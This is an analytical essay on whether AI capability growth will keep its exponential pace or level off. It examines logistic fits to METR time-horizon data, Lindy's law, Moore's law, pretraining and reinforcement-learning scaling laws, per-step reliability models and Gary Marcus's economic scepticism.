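Exponential growth in any physical quantity has to end, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. In an epidemic, for example, cases multiply while almost everyone is susceptible, then growth slows as fewer people are left to infect, and the total levels off. Sceptics of fast AI progress often argue that growth in AI capabilities must also slow at some point, because chips, electricity and money are finite.

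That is true of the inputs, but a ceiling affects a five-year forecast only if AI gets close to it before 2031. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that if a process levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a fast-growth curve may fit only briefly and still cover a very large range of capabilities. Sceptics therefore need some idea of where the ceiling is, and test results provide very little information about that.

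### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The simplest S-curve, the logistic, is exponential growth with a braking term subtracted:

dy/dt = ky − ky²/L

Here y is the measured quantity, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, the braking term is tiny. Let E be the value that y would have reached without any braking. Solving the equation gives

y/E = 1 − y/L.

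The curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the inflection point. If a model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the shortfall is 1.2% for a ceiling of 1,000 hours and 0.12% for a ceiling of 10,000 hours. METR's estimates, with their usual error of a factor of two, are far too imprecise to distinguish those ceilings from each other or from no ceiling.

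*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that a logistic curve has three free parameters, so three perfect measurements would determine it, but a little noise leaves the parameters very uncertain. Independent errors would average out over enough measurements, but METR tests models on the same tasks, so their results share some error that testing more models would not remove.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* reports that S-curves often fit past data impressively but tend to predict later data poorly unless the fitted data run from before the inflection point to after it. This is because measurements from the growth phase give a good estimate of k but little information about the braking term in the equation. During that phase, forecasters need evidence other than the curve to estimate the ceiling.

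### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and argued that AI had already passed the inflection point, which they dated to 6 June 2025. Their version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, makes the same case and concludes that the data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods.

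A logistic curve is at half its maximum when it inflects, so the date of the inflection implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates for the leading models of that period: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. A curve that inflected at 1.5 to 2 hours in June 2025 would level off at about 3 to 4 hours.

METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, a result that the fitted data did not include. The interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so that estimate alone could not refute the curve, but later ones could. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the curve's implied ceiling by the same percentage puts it at roughly 5 to 6 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version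 of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and that even the bottom of the model's interval was 8.5 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, which is six to nine times the adjusted ceiling.

The choice of scale helps explain how the fit went wrong. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimised squared errors in hours, whereas METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of hours. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 12 minutes instead of 4, and GPT-5 a horizon of 150 minutes instead of 137, the first error is a factor of three and the second is 9%. The squared errors in minutes are 64 and 169, so the GPT-5 error counts for more than twice as much. When the errors are measured in logarithms, the GPT-4 error counts for almost 150 times as much. A fit in hours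 therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models rather than on the years of steady multiplication before them.

Fitting a curve to task lengths in hours would suit an employer who wants to predict the length of the next model's tasks to within an hour. It is a poor way to test for exponential growth, because the evidence for that is in the ratios between successive models' task lengths.

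Those ratios are further evidence against a single logistic curve, whose proportional growth rate, k(1 − y/L), can only fall as y rises. By the inflection point that rate has halved, so the doubling time has doubled. METR's doubling times became shorter over years when, under the fitted curve, they should have lengthened.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible model, in which capability is the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. They estimated that the base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and that the reasoning component would pass its own on 6 June 2026. In this model, base models were improving more slowly, but reasoning raised total capability. Once gains from reasoning also slowed, progress would level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

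This version was hard to test at first, because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The evidence since then is unfavourable. Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A curve that began to flatten below such a trend in July would be lower still, but the best models had reached about 40 hours by November. METR estimated most of the human times for its new long tasks instead of measuring them, so the 40-hour figure could be well off, but it would have to be at least double the true figure to fit the flattening curve.

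Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their model only on the data used to fit it, that it had more parameters than METR's line, and that the assumption that its components multiply still needed validation. They presented it as a plausible alternative that showed how fragile exponential forecasts were, and called for better ways to evaluate such forecasts. Their general point about fragility still holds even though their curve failed. The exception for breakthroughs is harder to defend, because a forecaster can explain any continued growth afterwards by adding another component. To make the claim testable, a forecaster would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

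### How long should a trend last?

Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually bends, but argues that this is no reason to expect the bend now. His examples are forecasts that predicted a bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that solar installation would level off, but it kept growing. His leading example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

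Alexander recommends starting from the mechanism behind a trend. An epidemiologist can predict when an epidemic will slow by knowing how fast the disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people are susceptible. Where nobody understands the mechanism, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to have come just before the end.

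His version can be written as a formula. If a trend has lasted for a years, the chance that it will last at least s more is

P = a/(a + s).

A trend that has lasted a years has a one-half chance of lasting another a years. Alexander dates the modern period of AI progress from 2019, so a is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The same formula gives a 58% chance that it survives for five years. This does not come close to showing that fast growth will continue to 2031, but it is enough that anyone who confidently expects a plateau next year needs to justify that view.

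The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander writes that a trend's age should be counted from the last change in its shape, and several measures of AI capability changed slope in 2024. Counting from April of that year, the recent fast growth was about 2.7 years old in December 2026, which gives it a 35% chance of lasting another five years. Counting from 2019 gives a higher chance, but for the weaker claim that progress will continue at some exponential rate. The rule doesn't predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or speeding up.

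It is also doubtful that forecasters observe a trend at a random moment in its life, as Lindy's law assumes. People pay most attention to a trend after it has produced spectacular results, which may be late in its life. The law is best used as a starting point by someone who knows nothing else about the trend, but AI forecasters know something about the growth of data centres and the cost of training.

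### Airspeed and computer chips

Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example of a technological S-curve. The official record for crewed aircraft shows a long rise and a very long plateau.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Propeller | 204 km/h |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 km/h |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 km/h |
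| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 km/h |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 km/h |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet, working partly as a ramjet | 3,530 km/h |

Between 1934 and 1939 the airspeed record rose by only 6%. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve at that point would have correctly predicted a plateau for propeller aircraft but missed the gains from jets, which first flew in August 1939. A forecaster in 1976 could have made the opposite error. The record had been rising for 70 years, so Lindy's law gave even odds of another 70, but nobody has broken it since. Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched in mid-air and therefore outside this category, had exceeded 7,200 km/h in 1967. Alexander says there was not enough economic or political will to develop something better. A plateau can therefore begin well below the physical limit, when further progress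 costs more than anyone will pay.

Transistor counts on computer chips, by contrast, grew exponentially for half a century. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. That is 24.6 doublings in 50 years, or about one every two years. A forecast based on Lindy's law would have been too cautious in 1975, when the trend was little more than a decade old, and so would one that assumed the chipmaking methods of the time set the limit.

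The same chips also reached a plateau in clock speed, the number of basic cycles per second. Intel's processors went from 740 kilohertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 12 doublings in 33 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage as they made transistors smaller, which limited the heat. When they could no longer lower it much, faster clocks made chips too hot. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Someone who predicted in 2004 that "progress in chips" would continue could have been right about transistor counts but badly wrong about clock speeds.

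We can't estimate how long technological trends typically last from these cases, because they were chosen for being famous, and trends that ended early rarely become famous. But the cases do support Alexander's preference for mechanisms. Someone who understood jet engines in 1939, or heat in chips in 2004, could have predicted the next decade better than someone who fitted an S-curve or an exponential to the record.

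### The effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law looks steady only if one leaves out the work that went into it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort by the research spending of semiconductor companies, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 this effort rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

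The result shows how exponential growth can slow even when there is no upper limit. Density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years. If research productivity fell by the same proportion each time, every doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before. Had companies kept their research effort constant, the first doubling would have taken two years and the fifth 3.4 years. Density would still have risen without limit, but its curve on a logarithmic scale would have become less and less steep.

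Something similar could happen to AI. Test results have grown since 2019 alongside very fast growth in computing power and spending. If spending stops accelerating, the doubling time could lengthen even if researchers never run out of ideas. The chip industry took four decades to increase its inputs 18-fold. AI companies have increased theirs much faster, so they may also run into limits of money and power much sooner.

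### How successive S-curves add up

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by replacing techniques that were reaching their limits. They stretched the silicon to make current flow faster, changed the insulating material inside transistors, and then made transistors three-dimensional instead of flat. Each improvement roughly followed its own S-curve, but overall progress stayed close to exponential.

This works mathematically if the curves arrive on schedule. Suppose that a new S-curve begins every T years and each has a ceiling c times as high as the last. Shifting the whole series forward by T years simply multiplies every term by c:

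y(t + T) = c · y(t)

The sum of the successive S-curves grows exponentially, with brief slowdowns. If a new curve with a ceiling ten times higher arrives every four years, the sum grows tenfold every four years. If the next curve is late, the slowdown becomes a plateau. Growth speeds up if new curves arrive more often or have higher ceilings.

Multiplying a fixed set of S-curves, by contrast, produces growth that slows from the start, because fewer curves contribute as they level off one after another. Ge and colleagues analysed the product of k equally spaced curves and showed that it initially grows like e^(kx), where each curve on its own would grow like e^x. With ten curves, the initial growth rate is about ten times the rate when only one is left. Such a product cannot produce the faster growth seen since 2024 unless a new component appears partway through, as reasoning models did.

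In both kinds of model, AI's ceiling depends on the supply of new techniques. Past data can show how often these arrived and how much each one added. But AI has had only a few since 2019, depending on what one counts, and that is too few to establish how often to expect more.

### Early signs of a bend

A bend would appear first as a longer doubling time. On a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time reaches 5.3 months at a quarter of the ceiling and eight months at half. Growth from a quarter to half of the ceiling takes only about six months, and from half to 90% about 13 months. Forecasters would therefore have little warning, and noise would hide the slowdown for much of that time. If the doubling time suddenly rose from four months to eight, the horizon would be half its expected value after eight months, which is within METR's usual error for a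 single model. After 16 months it would be a quarter of its expected value. If growth stopped completely, the horizon would be a quarter of its expected value after eight months.

Several models from different companies falling below the trend would be better evidence of a slowdown than one disappointing release. Comparisons between models are more precise than the estimates for each model, so a slowdown might become visible sooner than the error bars suggest. The slowdown would also have to appear on tests that the models have not saturated. Judging curves by how well they predict later results, as Epoch AI does, would guard against an S-curve that only fits past data.

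The time horizon showed no such slowdown in November 2026. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models improved even on judgement tasks, where they remain weak. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a growth rate.

The best candidate for a bend in the curve is the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon for real work between June and October 2026. Drawing on Naam's analysis of the companies' data, Faisal puts that horizon at about 16 minutes and Google's at nine, both at an 80% success rate.

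A slowdown predicted from a mechanism would be more informative than one found by fitting curves. *METR Time Horizons* predicted one after METR revised its tasks in January 2026. It estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Companies can increase that share much faster than their total budgets only while it is small. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. If it comes in 2027 and growth returns to threefold a year, the horizon will double about every seven and a half months, which is still exponential growth.

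## Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Forecasters who reason from the causes of AI progress need to know how much additional spending improves models. Researchers have measured this closely for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). A scaling law is a formula that relates the model's prediction error to its size, training data or training compute. Optimists and sceptics cite the same laws, because the error falls very smoothly but each further reduction takes far more resources than the last.

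### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

The usual measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability of the token that actually came next). A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only one resource held the model back, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

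L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the compute, split optimally between model size and training. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no visible bend, though Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

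Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because even an ideal reader could not fully predict text. The other terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited training data. The new fit also changed the recommended split of compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that clearly outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute.

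These formulas are less reliable for forecasting than their smooth curves suggest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, with up to 50 times the compute of any run in the fit. The formula had matched the full data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. If compute grows fourfold each year, a 50-fold increase takes less than three years. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one range to another.

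### A millionfold increase to halve the error

An exponent of 0.05 is very small. Leaving the floor aside, the 2020 law for compute gives these results:

| Compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.966 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.794 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 50% |

Taking logarithms shows what this means over time:

ln L = constant − 0.05 ln C

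If compute C grows by the same factor every year, ln C rises linearly and ln L, the log of the loss, falls linearly. For example, if effective compute grew 12-fold a year, a loss of 3 would fall to 2.65, 2.34, 2.07, 1.83 and 1.61 over five years. The yearly improvements shrink only slowly, so progress on this measure is roughly linear, but this requires compute to grow exponentially, to almost 250,000 times its starting level. If compute instead rose by the same amount each year and reached six times its starting level after five years, the loss would fall by less than 9% in total.

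*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), written by the philosopher Toby Ord and published by Forethought, centres on diminishing returns. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people who had to multiply their resources by 70 for each visible improvement would conclude that their approach was failing. Better algorithms reduce the compute required but don't change the exponent. Ord told 80,000 Hours that companies had already increased compute a millionfold, and that each further halving of the error would require another millionfold increase.

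Ord thinks AI progress per year was impressive because companies were able to raise their spending enormously, even though progress per dollar was unimpressive. He also allows that a model's practical and financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy.

*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* points out that returns to scale have always diminished, and reserves the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict. Sceptics often mean this stronger claim. In November 2026 the AI100 study, Stanford University's long-running series of reports on AI, concluded that scaling was hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their pretraining losses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a common yardstick for AI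 developers, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that loss is still falling in both companies' data, so pretraining has not stopped improving. But the curves plot loss against time rather than compute, so they don't show whether each unit of compute still reduces loss as much as the known power laws predict.

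### What a small fall in error is worth

The main reply to Ord's arithmetic is that nobody wants a lower loss for its own sake. Halving the loss from 3 to 1.5 raises the typical probability of the right token from 5% to 22%, and smaller falls have also accompanied large gains in ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) includes Anthropic's figures for loss on OpenAI's scale, which are about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's loss is only 3% lower, yet it scores 137 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-4o scores 127. If Epoch AI's rule of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon carries over to the AECI, that gap means a time horizon four times as long. A single pair of models with different later training can't establish how much ability a given fall in loss adds, but it does show that a percentage change in loss is a poor guide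 to the change in ability.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a mechanism. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the number of steps the model can complete half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon |
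|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. If p is the accuracy per step and H is the horizon, the number of steps the model can complete with a 50% chance of success, then H is approximately 0.69/(1 − p) when p is close to 1, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps require accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Steady exponential growth in the horizon therefore corresponds to smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step.

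This is a good answer to someone who infers a plateau from flattening scores on short tests, but only a partial answer to Ord, because the horizon still doubles only when the step error halves. If step errors fell as slowly as the loss does under the 2020 law, each doubling of the horizon would require a millionfold increase in compute. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the horizon would grow by only 13% a year. The horizon METR measured grew 3.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. For the same model to produce that growth, the step error would have to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of effective compute, an exponent ten times that of the 2020 law.

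The floor in the 2022 formula makes such a difference possible. If the loss is 2.0 and 1.8 of it is irreducible, a 5% fall to 1.9 removes half of the error that a model could have avoided. The loss also averages over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with whether a program works. Mistakes that matter could therefore become rare much faster than the total loss falls. This is plausible, but the pretraining laws do not establish it, and Sinha and colleagues call for scaling laws that measure horizon length directly.

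### Are the steps independent?

The formula for H assumes that a model's accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with an exercise that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

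All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have lasted 69 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task was so easy that size should hardly have mattered. The test included at most four sizes from each model family, too few to establish a scaling law.

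Accuracy per turn fell partly because models did worse after seeing their own mistakes. To separate this from the effect of a longer text, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Making models larger removed most of the difficulty with long texts but not the sensitivity to past mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this sensitivity.

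In another version, models had to process as many words as they could in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900, so both were more than 99.9% accurate per step even though GPT-5 processed about five times as many words. The exercise differs greatly from real work, in which a model chooses among many possible actions and can often undo a bad one. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

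*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) analyzes METR's data and proposes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% were reasonably close to this. Human results did not fit, because people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%.

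In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more general curve to METR's data:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but roughly the same k.

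A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents that survive the early minutes are more likely to be working on easy ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail, which supports this explanation. If failures were random slips at independent steps, results would vary much more between attempts. On many tasks, the model seems to lack something specific that more attempts or slightly more care would not supply.

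The per-step model is therefore wrong in detail, but its central point doesn't depend on a constant k. With k at 0.6, doubling the 50% horizon requires the failure rate at each moment to fall by about a third, rather than by half, so modest gains in reliability would lengthen that horizon even more readily than the simple formula implies. But for a given 50% horizon, a lower k shortens the horizon at high reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes if k were 1, but under 40 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work would require, are deeply uncertain.

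### Returns to reinforcement learning

Since 2024 much of the improvement in AI has come after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on the AECI, 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. Its successor, o3, scores 149 with almost the same loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan argues against relying on loss alone because it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. For the same reason, the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 are not enough to determine how fast capabilities will grow.

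Reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how often models solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training data. The pass rate R followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. As with any percentage score, some of the flattening comes from the measure itself. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, the formula reduces to

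odds of success = (C/C_mid)^B.

The log-odds of a benchmark score can rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, without any slowdown in underlying capability, even as the score itself levels off near 100%. Only a ceiling well below 100% is evidence that a method has reached its limit.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares the returns to reinforcement learning with those to longer thinking, in which a model generates more reasoning before it answers. Ord read both from OpenAI's charts of results on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Accuracy typically rose from 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for thinking, while the same gain from reinforcement learning took 10,000 times as much training compute. Each tenfold increase in thinking therefore multiplies the odds of success by four, compared with two for reinforcement learning.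 OpenAI's results from o1 and o3 fit the reinforcement learning figure well, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

Having a model think for longer is a cheaper way to achieve a given gain than training it more, but a company pays for training once and for thinking every time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI's researchers agreed that models often gain more from extra thinking than from extra training. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the dollar cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so answers that are expensive today may soon be cheap. It also describes the data on reinforcement learning as limited, and notes that such training can let a model do tasks that it couldn't have solved before with any amount of thinking.

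In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found support for both straight-line growth and saturation. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and on mathematics with some programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps, a straight line against the logarithm of compute and an S-curve with a ceiling. The curves were often almost indistinguishable. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve predicted. Predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

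Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied scaling outside language models in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), training agents to play two video games. They had agents compete on the same game levels and gave them Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Ratings rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it in about four contests out of five. Results from small runs could be used to predict ratings at up to 100 times their scale, but the average game score was much less predictable. They also found a range in which the usual relation between compute and the best model size reversed, and they doubt that every task has a scaling law.

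It is unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches models new methods or mainly makes them use methods they already have. In most of Cheng and colleagues' tests, the trained model succeeded more often on its first try but was less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024 tries. It had concentrated on fewer strategies, averaging 2.66 per question instead of 3.24. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both measures improved. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing strategies, pretraining limits what it can achieve.

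That limit can move with more pretraining or a larger model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess models that were pretrained on human games and then trained with reinforcement learning. More pretraining kept raising the share of problems the models could solve when allowed many attempts. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a smaller one, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore build on each other, and a curve fitted to reinforcement learning on one fixed model will tend to flatten sooner than progress across successive models.

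### Was the speed-up since 2024 a one-off?

The most specific argument for a slowdown is that further increases in reinforcement learning will require much more total compute. When reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. When the two are equal, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated that by October 2025 companies had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. In July, xAI had suggested that its Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and expected perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add relatively little to total compute.

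After that, he argued, the poor returns would start to matter. He treated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a 100-fold increase in pretraining. Earlier estimates equated this with about 1,000 times as much thinking, which by his two-to-one rule equals a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, one such step would take five years of the world's electricity production. On this view, the trend since 2024 has been fast because reinforcement learning used little compute, and growth should slow as it comes to use more.

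If compute for reinforcement learning grew only fourfold a year and each tenfold increase doubled the odds of success, the odds would rise by about 50% a year. The time horizon would then grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 a year, for values of METR's steepness β between 0.5 and 1. This is only a rough guide, because AIME problems differ from METR's tasks, but the predicted growth is far slower than the roughly tenfold annual rate observed in November 2026.

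Other results from 2026 also went against the prediction. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) concluded from Claude Mythos Preview's ECI score that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published that autumn, found that progress had been faster since October 2025 than before. The main evidence for the prediction is the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon for real work, but that evidence covers only four months.

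Ord's cost arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as it was for o1 and o3 and that little else improves. Epoch AI had already doubted the first assumption, and falling pretraining losses are evidence against his remark that pretraining had stalled. Companies keep secret how they divide their compute, so some may have had more room for cheap growth than he supposed. The version of the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* also allowed for the slowdown to come as late as 2027. Forecasters should still expect some slowdown, because further growth in reinforcement learning now requires growth in the whole budget. But the end of the cheap increases is not enough reason to treat a return to the old rate as the default after 2026.

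### Gary Marcus's case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known advocate of the view that this approach to AI faces diminishing returns. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, not laws of nature. His current argument is more economic. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that companies training similar models on similar data cannot keep a lead, so they compete on price and struggle to profit. He also argues that training is becoming more expensive, answering questions remains expensive, and customers see little return because the models are unreliable. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. He accepts that the technology may be improving, but doubts it is improving fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested.

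The case is stronger because steady progress from scaling requires exponentially growing inputs, and someone has to pay for them. If a model that costs ten times as much to train is only somewhat more reliable, and competition passes most of the benefit to customers, revenue may not cover the next tenfold increase. Progress would then slow even without a technical barrier, as it did with the airspeed record. The uncertainty about 99% horizons strengthens this argument, since a business that needs near-perfect work might pay little for a system that completes a two-day task half the time.

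The argument has been a poor forecast of capabilities. Since 2022, models' time horizons on METR's tasks have grown from a few minutes or less to about 40 hours, and the pace of growth has increased. Reasoning models greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming, where progress should have stalled if the argument were right. Marcus was right that scaling pretraining would not be enough by itself, in that companies also needed reinforcement learning and longer thinking. But they found those methods quickly and within the same general approach.

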